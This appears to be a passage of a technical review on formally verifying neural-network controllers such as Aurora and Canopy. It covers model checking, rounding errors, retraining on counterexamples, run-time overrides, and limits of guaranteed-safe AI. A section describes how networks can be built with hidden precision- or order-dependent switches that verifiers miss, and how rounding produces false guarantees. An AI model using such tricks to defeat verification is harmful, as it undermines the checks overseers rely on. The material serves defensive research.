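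Edoardo Bacci and David Parker developed this approach for neural controllers. Their *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers deterministic controllers in environments that behave randomly, for example because of faults or noisy sensors. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds controllers that choose actions at random. They divide the state space into regions and calculate the lowest and highest probability with which the network chooses each action in each region. This gives a finite model with ranges instead of exact probabilities. A model checker then calculates a bound on the probability of reaching a failure state within a fixed number of steps. If the bound is too loose, they split the regions further.

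Suppose Pensieve chooses too high a bitrate with a probability between 1% and 3% whenever the buffer is nearly empty. Over ten such decisions, the probability of at least one bad choice is between 9.6% and 26.3%. An operator can compare the upper figure with a target. Bacci and Parker tested their methods on small control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, whose states have only a few numbers.

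*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) requires the user to describe the environment as a finite Markov decision process with known probabilities. The tool starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds the states that can follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. The model checker Storm then calculates quantities such as the probability of ever reaching a failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the method to random controllers by following every action that has a positive probability.

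COOL-MC runs the neural network without analyzing its neurons, so the number of states limits it far more than the size of the neural network. Even if each of Aurora's three measurements could take only ten values, there would be 1,000 possible combinations at each step and 10³⁰ possible histories after ten steps. The result also depends on the probabilities that the user assigns to the environment. Nobody knows these for the Internet, and whiRL avoids the problem by leaving them out. One can treat the environment as nondeterministic and assign probabilities only to the controller, but the bounds then describe the worst possible network conditions, which may be far worse than any real ones.

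### Rounding

Solvers treat weights and inputs as real numbers, but computers round them. A number in single precision, the usual format for neural networks, has 24 significant binary digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. A computer working from left to right gets 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 digits and is rounded to 2²⁴. If it subtracts first, it gets the correct answer, 1. The result therefore depends on the order of operations, which can differ between processors, software libraries and even runs of the same program.

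The toy network shows this effect at the input (−0.4, −1), where its output in real arithmetic is exactly 4. Single precision cannot store −0.4 exactly and uses about −0.400000006 instead. For this stored value, exact arithmetic gives *b* ≈ 3.00000003, *c* = *b* + 1 ≈ 4.00000003 and *d* = *b* − 3 ≈ 0.00000003, so the output *c* − 2*d* is about 3.99999997. Single-precision arithmetic rounds *b* to 3, so *c* is 4, *d* is 0 and the output is again 4. A correct proof that the mathematical network's output is below 4 at the stored input would therefore not hold for the program.

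Such tiny differences matter when a property depends on whether a controller's output is exactly zero. In the counterexample to Aurora's third property, the output under heavy loss is 0. A running network might round it to a very small negative number, which technically satisfies the property. Cordeiro and colleagues report that some counterexamples from competition benchmarks disappear in this way.

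Proofs are also sensitive to rounding. Eliyahu and colleagues found no loop in which Aurora's output is always exactly zero under excellent conditions. But the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + α*a*, where *a* is the output, and with α = 0.01 this factor rounds to 1 in single precision whenever *a* is between 0 and about 0.000006. If the output stayed in that range, the sending rate would never change, even though the output was never zero. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in single precision. A monotonicity property with no tolerance for rounding error could therefore hold in exact arithmetic and fail in the program.

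Proving a property with a safety margin usually helps guard against rounding error. When a neuron adds up 30 products in single precision, the rounding error is at most about two millionths of the sum of their absolute values. Later layers can enlarge the error, depending on their weights. For a network with ordinary weights, a proof that Aurora's output is at most −0.001 probably ensures that the output stays negative after rounding, while a proof that it is below zero might not.

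However, the margin works only if the inputs are bounded. Aurora's heavy-loss queries set no upper limit on the sending ratio, so the rounding error has no limit either. For Custard, Kazak and colleagues allowed rates up to a billion megabits per second, and near that value neighbouring single-precision numbers are 64 apart. A realistic upper limit would exclude only inputs that will never occur, and it would make the proof more reliable.

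### Attacks that exploit rounding

In 2020, Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding could produce false guarantees for normally trained networks. They used image classifiers and the verifier MIPVerify, which checks that small changes to an image do not alter its classification. Their search had three steps:

1. They darkened an image until the verifier only just declared it safe.
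2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer.
3. They added random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels until the running network gave a different answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two data sets, with five ways of running the network, and the search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. On one data set, it succeeded for 25 of the 32 images with a fast convolution method on a graphics processor, but for only six with another method on the same processor. The verifier's answer had been the same for both methods.

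These failures occurred at the edge of the range that the verifier had found safe. Verifying a slightly larger range than needed might prevent them, but Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing. They are right in principle, since only a calculated bound on the rounding error shows that a margin is large enough.

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently on different computers. They inserted a neuron that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The rest of the network uses this result to switch between normal and wrong answers. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another was sensitive to the order of additions, and on the same graphics processor with the same software, its accuracy was 98.11% when it processed images in groups of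 ten and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

Szász and colleagues gave these networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the switch that depends on precision and the hardest of the three switches that depend on the order of additions. However, none of the eight computing environments they tried triggered that hardest switch. They did not test Marabou, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists it, along with α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, among the tools that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations.

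Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the mathematical network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed program. A verifier can round all its own calculations safely and still be unsound in practice, because the deployed program may add the same numbers in a different order. This problem is separate from the bugs that caused the wrong answers Ladner and colleagues counted, and it would remain in a verifier with no bugs.

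Murray examined a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, he found no test image with a false guarantee when the permitted change was of the usual size. False guarantees occurred only for changes between roughly 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

He then altered the weights by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it multiplies the rounding error by about a million. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found a permitted change that altered the running network's answer. For a classifier of everyday objects, it found such changes for 370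 images, or 7.9% of those approved.

A team that trains and verifies its own congestion controller can treat rounding as a small risk if the properties it verifies include a margin. This does not hold for a controller downloaded from someone else, because its weights may have been chosen to exploit rounding, and a proof in real arithmetic does not protect against that.

### Closing the arithmetic gap

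One remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the output and require at least that much margin. Murray built a certifier that does this for networks of fully connected ReLU layers. With this margin, the share of handwritten digits that were both certified and correctly classified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. For the everyday objects, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, although extra measurements before deployment raised it to 27.52%. There was no loss in double precision. The certifier checks small changes around a given input, so it cannot handle whiRL's queries about wide ranges of states, but the same kind of error bound could supply the margin for them.

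Another remedy is to make the program do its arithmetic the same way every time. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is sound in practice if it follows the exact order, precision and rounding rules of a deterministic program. This would be slow and hard to enforce for a large model on a graphics processor. Aurora has only 48 neurons and makes one decision per monitor interval, so it can run in double precision on a single processor core, with every addition in a fixed order, with almost no overhead.

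Networks that use only integers avoid most rounding problems, but they need different solvers. One can also verify the program code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that earlier attempts with general software verifiers had mixed results. Its test programs became part of the annual software verification competition in 2026. Murray mentions a benchmark with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, on which software verifiers solve only a few instances. Small controllers may be a better target because they have much less code to check.

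### Could such guarantees extend to general AI systems?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to obtain guarantees of this kind for far more capable systems by combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. These correspond to the transition relation, property and solver in whiRL. Where certainty isn't possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an upper bound on the probability of harm, similar to the bounds that Bacci and Parker calculate.

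Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees against major AI threats are very unlikely in the near term. He pointed out that proofs concern symbols, that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or human behaviour, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He expected at most guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. The small controllers help test this dispute because they show what a successful proof needed.

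Aurora's transition relation contains no physics, only a sliding history and bounds on the new measurements. This supports the reply that a world model need not be complete, because an over-approximation is enough for a valid proof. But for the proof to succeed, the model must still exclude harmful outcomes that would not happen in reality. If a model of a general assistant allows people to react to an email in any way at all, every email can lead to disaster and no assistant can be verified. Ruling out unrealistic reactions requires the knowledge that Dickson says is missing. Arun and colleagues had the same difficulty with a single network path, because their early models allowed paths on which no algorithm performs well.

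Eliyahu and colleagues avoided measuring Aurora's starting conditions by letting it start in any state. They could do this because a sender can respond correctly to any history of losses and delays. A useful proof about a general system, however, would have to exclude states of the world in which a catastrophe is already under way. Someone would then have to check that the real world is not in one of those states.

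The k-induction proofs for Aurora cover runs of any length, so Dickson's expectation that guarantees will hold only for short periods is too pessimistic for controllers. The proofs work because the same ten intervals of measurements describe the sender's situation however long it has been running. But a system that changes its surroundings, for example by installing software or persuading people, soon encounters situations that its model doesn't describe.

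Verification requires a specification. The rule "slow down when at least half the packets are lost" translates directly into bounds on Aurora's inputs and output, but experts could write such rules only for extreme conditions, not for a mediocre connection. "Cause no serious harm" has no comparable translation. The proposal is much more convincing for systems with a narrow task, such as keeping the voltages in a power grid within fixed limits, where engineers already have numerical requirements.

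Solvers can verify properties of Aurora because its network is tiny, but the networks behind general AI systems are far too large for solvers to handle. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro suggested having the AI system write a program and a proof that the program is safe, instead of proving something about the network. A small, trusted checker then examines the proof, so it does not matter how the AI system found it.

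By 2026, AI could do much of the work of writing proofs, as Murray's certifier illustrates. Under his direction, Claude Code and ChatGPT helped develop the certifier's theory and a formal version of it, which the proof assistant Rocq checked. Murray audited the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. However, the certifier he ran in his experiments is a separate Python program without a proof. A person still has to decide whether the theorem is the right one to prove, and the running program may differ from the verified one.

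This progress addresses only part of Dickson's argument, because he was mainly concerned about models of the physical world. Unlike a proof about a certifier, a proof that a general AI system will not help anyone build a weapon needs such a model.

Attacks that exploit rounding matter more for general AI systems than for Aurora. Nobody expects a congestion controller like Aurora to work against its own verification, so it is reassuring that rounding errors are small in ordinarily trained networks. Guarantees for general AI systems should hold even if the system, or someone with access to its weights, is trying to defeat them. Szász and colleagues have shown that a network can contain harmful behaviour that a verifier can miss if it ignores how the deployed program calculates, so a verifier for such a system would have to cover the actual program and hardware.

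## Using counterexamples and proofs to select, retrain and override controllers

A developer whose controller fails a check can discard the network, retrain it or add code that overrides it. A counterexample justifies any of these steps, but only a proof gives a guarantee afterwards, and the scope of that guarantee depends on the method.

### Choosing among many trained controllers

Training involves chance, so different random seeds produce different networks. The whiRL 2.0 team had already found that Aurora controllers with similar rewards can respond differently to packet loss. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) used such differences to choose a controller for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map.

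The robot's network receives seven laser distance readings, taken 30° apart, and the direction and distance of the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. Amir and colleagues collected 260 networks from each of three standard training algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO), all with a success rate of at least 96% in training. They used Marabou to check six properties of each network.

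Three of the properties forbid the robot from driving into an obstacle when it could turn away. The other three forbid loops in which it turns on the spot forever even though a way is open. Each turn is 30°, the angle between neighbouring sensors, so a turn shifts the readings by one place, much like Aurora's history. A full circle takes 12 turns, so the query needs 12 copies of the network. The table shows how many of the 260 networks violated each property, with unresolved queries in brackets.

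| Violation | Decisions | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hits an obstacle straight ahead | 1 | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| hits an obstacle slightly to the left | 1 | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| hits an obstacle slightly to the right | 1 | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| alternates between left and right turns | 2 | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| circles to the left | 12 | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| circles to the right | 12 | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

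Of the 780 networks, 752 (96%) violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. Both networks that satisfied all six were trained with PPO. Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a physical robot and confirmed that the ones that the solver had flagged did behave badly.

Selection leaves the weights unchanged, so every proof about a selected network still applies to it, however many candidates the developer rejected. Test scores become less reliable as the number of candidates grows, because the best of 780 scores is partly due to luck and will probably drop in a new test.

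Selection concentrates the solver's errors among the networks that pass. If a solver wrongly passed one bad network in 400, about two of 780 would pass by mistake, which is as many as passed here. A second solver could recheck the two selected networks with only 12 queries.

Time-outs also need careful interpretation, because a query that times out yields neither a proof nor a counterexample. The collision queries usually took seconds, but about 29% of the queries about full circles reached the 12-hour limit.

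Marabou found 2,126 collision violations. A search that follows the network's gradients needs less computation, but it found only 1,421 of them, missing about a third.

A robot that never moves forward would pass all three collision properties. Amir and colleagues therefore also used a binary search, like the one in whiRL 2.0, to measure how close an obstacle straight ahead can be before the network will no longer move the robot forward. One of the two remaining networks needed half as much space as the other, so it is likely to take shorter routes.

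Selection can succeed only if the pool contains a good candidate. All 260 DDQN networks could get stuck alternating between left and right turns, so a developer using that algorithm would have had to change the training. Training for longer is not a reliable fix. Amir and colleagues compared five networks from each random seed, taken at different stages of training, and found 21 cases with DDQN, ten with Reinforce and one with PPO in which a network avoided full circles at one stage but lost this ability later.

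### Training on counterexamples until a proof succeeds

Adding a counterexample to a network's training data with the right answer corrects only one of infinitely many inputs. In the toy network, for example, the output is 3 or more on over 6% of the input square, and correcting it at (−0.4, −1) may leave most of that area unchanged. The new weights can also cause violations elsewhere, so only another run of the solver can prove that the retrained network keeps its output below 3.

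In 2023, Wei, Jia and colleagues, in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, automated this cycle. Unlike the acceptance test that Eliyahu and colleagues had proposed, their tool uses the solver's answers to improve the network:

1. It trains the network on ordinary data.
2. It tests the network on counterexamples from earlier rounds. If the network still fails them, it goes back to training, which saves an expensive run of the solver.
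3. The solver checks the specification and collects several counterexamples from different parts of the input space.
4. The tool generates more examples around them, labels them according to the specification and adds them to the training data.

The cycle ends when the solver proves the specification, and the network then has the same guarantee as any other verified network. The cycle may never end, because a small network may be unable to satisfy the specification.

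Wei and colleagues tried Ouroboros on five components of computer systems. The table compares its running time with that of ordinary training and of a simpler cycle that only adds the solver's counterexamples. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary test data before and after verification.

| Component and requirement | Ordinary training | Simple cycle | Ouroboros | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
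| database index: predicted position of a record within 1,000 places of the true one | 34 s | 47 s | 47 s | not compared |
| memory manager: predicted lifetime of an object at most one class off | 5 s | 175 s | 25 s | 86.0% → 87.6% |
| query planner: a narrower query never gets a higher estimate of matching rows | 19 s | 114 s | 43 s | 88.9% → 88.0% |
| storage: a longer queue never lowers the predicted delay | 3 s | 90 s | 47 s | 96.1% → 97.7% |
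| Bloom filter, which tests whether an item is in a set: at most 2.5% false positives | 1 s | over 600 s | 474 s | 99.9% → 99.5% |

With the guarantee, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in two cases and rose in the other two, perhaps because the rules were true of the data and helped the network generalise. The Bloom filter's guarantee is weaker than it looks because Ouroboros, by default, measures the share of the input space where the rule holds. The 2.5% therefore applies to queries spread evenly over that space, but real queries may cluster where the network is wrong.

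Two of the verified networks also performed worse than conventional data structures. Looking up one key in the verified index took 351 microseconds, compared with 0.195 for a B-tree, the usual handwritten index. The verified Bloom filter was five to six times as large as a conventional one with a similar error rate, and about 28 times slower on single queries. Much of the delay comes from moving data to and from a graphics processor, and better engineering could reduce it. Still, it makes sense for an engineer who needs a guarantee to check first whether handwritten code already provides it.

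All five networks learn from examples with known answers rather than by reinforcement learning, so the tool can often label a counterexample correctly. For Aurora, the rule "slow down under heavy loss" gives only an inequality, with no single right output. In such cases, Ouroboros can add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the size of the violation. If the output must be below 10 and the network returns 20, the penalty is 10. A similar penalty could push Aurora's output below zero under heavy loss. But the five networks have between one and 13 inputs, and Wei and colleagues chose to train on counterexamples partly because useful ones are easy to find with so few inputs. They would be harder to find with Aurora's 30 inputs.

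### Adding worst-case bounds to the reward

Canopy uses verification during reinforcement learning. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) describe it in *C3*, under its original name. They built it on Orca, a congestion controller in which a neural network corrects the handwritten algorithm CUBIC. CUBIC proposes a congestion window, the amount of data that may be in transit at once. The network outputs a number *a* between −1 and 1, and Orca multiplies CUBIC's window by 2²ᵃ, a factor between a quarter and four.

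Yang and colleagues trained one controller on two rules about queueing delay, scaled from 0 to 1, and another on a rule about noise:

- If all recent delays are at least 0.75, the window must not grow.
- If all recent delays are at most 0.25, the window must not shrink.
- An error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

A rule that gives only a pass or a fail is a poor training signal, because an untrained network nearly always fails. Canopy therefore calculates how close the network is to a proof. For the first rule, it does the following at each training step:

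1. It takes the sender's current state and replaces the recent delays with the range from 0.75 to 1. All other inputs keep their measured values.
2. It divides this range into five parts.
3. It passes each part through the network as a set of intervals. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints *c* and half-widths *e*, and the layer has the weight matrix *M*, the weighted sums have midpoints *Mc* (plus the biases) and half-widths |*M*|*e*, where |*M*| contains the absolute values of the weights.
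4. It converts the resulting interval for *a* into an interval for the change in the window.
5. It calculates the share of that interval that obeys the rule. A share of 1 is a proof for this part of the range.

Suppose the last window was 120 packets, CUBIC proposes 100, and the bounds on *a* are −0.2 and 0.3. The new window is then between about 76 and 152 packets, a change of −44 to +32. About 58% of this interval satisfies the first rule, so the score is 0.58. Canopy averages the scores for the two delay rules and adds the average to Orca's usual reward, with weights of 25% for the rules and 75% for performance.

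Unlike most earlier queries about Aurora, this calculation includes some of the code around the network, because it bounds the window that the sender will use. But it covers a much narrower range of inputs, because a certificate holds only for the measured values of the other inputs, such as throughput and loss. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe a certificate as covering all network conditions that match the rule. The smoothed round-trip time is also held fixed, although it normally rises with queueing delay. Some of the states that Canopy checks may therefore be impossible, and it does not check realistic states with a different throughput.

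Yang and colleagues tested Canopy on 22 emulated links, dividing the delay range into 50 parts for greater precision. For the long-delay rule, they certified on average 54–69% of the parts for Canopy and 24–44% for Orca. For the short-delay rule, they certified 67–75% for Canopy and 14–43% for Orca. They certified all 50 parts for Canopy in 50–66% of steps for the long-delay rule and 62–71% for the short-delay rule. For the noise rule, they certified all parts in 44–70% of steps for Canopy and less than 5% for Orca.

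So even after this training, between about a third and a half of the steps lacked a complete certificate for a given delay rule. Yang and colleagues say that the method pushes a network towards full certification but may not reach it. An uncertified step may still satisfy the rule, because interval bounds are loose, as they were for the toy network. This looseness also complicates the comparison with Orca. Canopy rewards networks whose bounds are tight, so part of its lead may come from being easier to bound rather than behaving better. A complete solver could determine whether each uncertified step satisfies the rule, which would show how large that part is.

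Measured performance is separate evidence that behaviour improved. With small buffers, Canopy's 95th-percentile queueing delay, which only the slowest 5% of measurements exceed, was 7–38% lower than Orca's, and Canopy used 0.1–5% more of the available capacity. With large buffers, the delay was 29–78% lower, but Canopy used 7.5% less capacity on highly variable links. It is slow to use new capacity on such links because its rule for short delays takes effect only once the queue has nearly drained. Raising the weight of the rules from 25% to 75% cut delays by a further 42% and capacity use by about 10%.

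When Yang and colleagues added 5% noise to the measured delay, the controller trained on the noise rule lost at most 2% of its capacity use, while Orca lost up to 18%. For the delay rules, training slowed from 29.6 to 6.2 rounds per second.

During Orca's ordinary training, its reward rose while its score on the delay rules fell, so longer training on the original reward moved the network further from provably satisfying those rules.

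A few lines of code could also enforce the delay rules. If all recent delays are at least 0.75, the sender uses the smaller of the old and new windows, and if they are all at most 0.25, it uses the larger. Both rules then hold at every decision, whatever the network outputs. Training may still be worthwhile, because a network that has learned to react to delay may shrink the window when this code would only keep it constant. The noise rule is harder to enforce this way, because the code would need the output the network would have given for an accurate measurement.

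### Replacing unsafe actions at run time

For physical systems, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, generated the overriding code automatically. One of their examples is a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. The state consists of its angle η and its angular velocity ω, and the method has three steps:

1. A search finds a simple formula that imitates the network while avoiding unsafe states, such as "apply the control action −12.05η − 5.87ω".
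2. A constraint solver looks for a barrier certificate, which marks out a safe region that the pendulum never leaves while the formula controls it. If one formula cannot cover all the starting states, the tool adds others for the rest.
3. At run time, the code predicts the next state under the network's action. If this state is inside the region, the network acts. Otherwise the formula does.

Each step therefore ends inside the safe region, so the guarantee covers runs of any length. The proof does not involve the network's weights, so it still holds if the developer retrains or replaces the network.

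Zhu and colleagues simulated 15 systems, each for 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. Seven of the networks never failed, and the other eight each failed between 8 and 371 times. The overrides prevented all these failures. The table shows four of the systems.

| System | Failures without the override | Overridden decisions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
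| Convoy of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with a filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

In the convoy, the network often chose another unsafe action immediately after a correction, so the formula had to override it many times before the cars reached a state the network could handle. In the oscillator, 74% of the overrides prevented an unsafe decision and the rest were unnecessary. Even there, the formula overrode the network in less than 2% of steps.

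Keeping the network was worthwhile because all 15 systems settled faster under the network with the override than under the formulas alone. A model of data centre cooling, for instance, took 14.6 steps on average with the network and 40.1 without it.

This method needs a model that predicts the next state accurately, such as the equations of motion for a pendulum. Aurora's transition relation does not predict loss or latency, so no formula for the sending rate could provably keep the sender out of a lossy state. If the model is wrong, the guarantee may fail. Zhu and colleagues allow for disturbances within fixed bounds but assume that one can estimate these bounds by fitting a normal distribution to measurements. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so a disturbance may exceed any bound obtained this way. When the system changes, it needs a new override. Generating one for a pendulum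 0.3 kilograms heavier took just under ten minutes, less than half the time needed to train a new network.

### Objections to override rules

Wei and colleagues give three reasons for training verified networks instead of correcting their outputs. One is that overrides slow down a database index, whose purpose is to answer faster than a B-tree. This matters less for Aurora, because a few comparisons per monitor interval would hardly delay it.

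Another problem is maintenance, because the rule and the network are separate components that must stay consistent. If a developer changes the units of an input and updates only the network, the rule will react to the wrong situations. Zhu and colleagues' formulas avoid part of this problem because they remain valid when the network changes, but they also depend on what the measurements mean.

The third objection is that some requirements cannot be expressed as corrections to individual decisions. Wei and colleagues give the example of non-starvation, which requires that a scheduler never leave a job waiting forever. Each decision to start another job first may be reasonable, even though an endless series of such decisions violates the requirement.

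A deadline makes such a rule possible. Suppose that no job runs for longer than 20 steps. Once a job has waited for 100 steps, the code could block all other jobs from starting until this one fits. The running jobs all finish within 20 steps, so the waiting job starts after waiting at most 120 steps, provided that no other job has priority over it. This guarantee requires no analysis of the network, but the code must track waiting times, part of the cluster stands idle while the large job waits for space, and in a busy cluster the rule may end up making many of the decisions that the network was supposed to make.

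### Falling back on unfamiliar inputs

When no model of the environment is available, a monitor can compare current measurements with those from training and hand control to a default policy, such as CUBIC, if they differ too much. The monitor needs neither a transition relation nor a list of forbidden actions, but it guarantees little. The network can still make mistakes in familiar states, and in unfamiliar ones the default policy may do worse than the network would have.

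In Custard's tests, a monitor sensitive to the latency noise that reduced throughput could have switched to CUBIC in time. But the same monitor might also have needlessly replaced Custard on the unusually slow links where it did well.

A proof can provide a more exact trigger. Zangooei and colleagues proved three properties of Aurora for inputs in the middle 70% of each range. The sender could let the network act only when all nine inputs lie in that region and use CUBIC otherwise, which would take 18 comparisons per decision. The proofs would then cover every decision by the network, but not the switch between the two controllers, where a tiny change in one measurement could still turn an increase in the sending rate into a decrease. Quiet links without loss probably lie at the edge of the range, in which case CUBIC would handle all of them.
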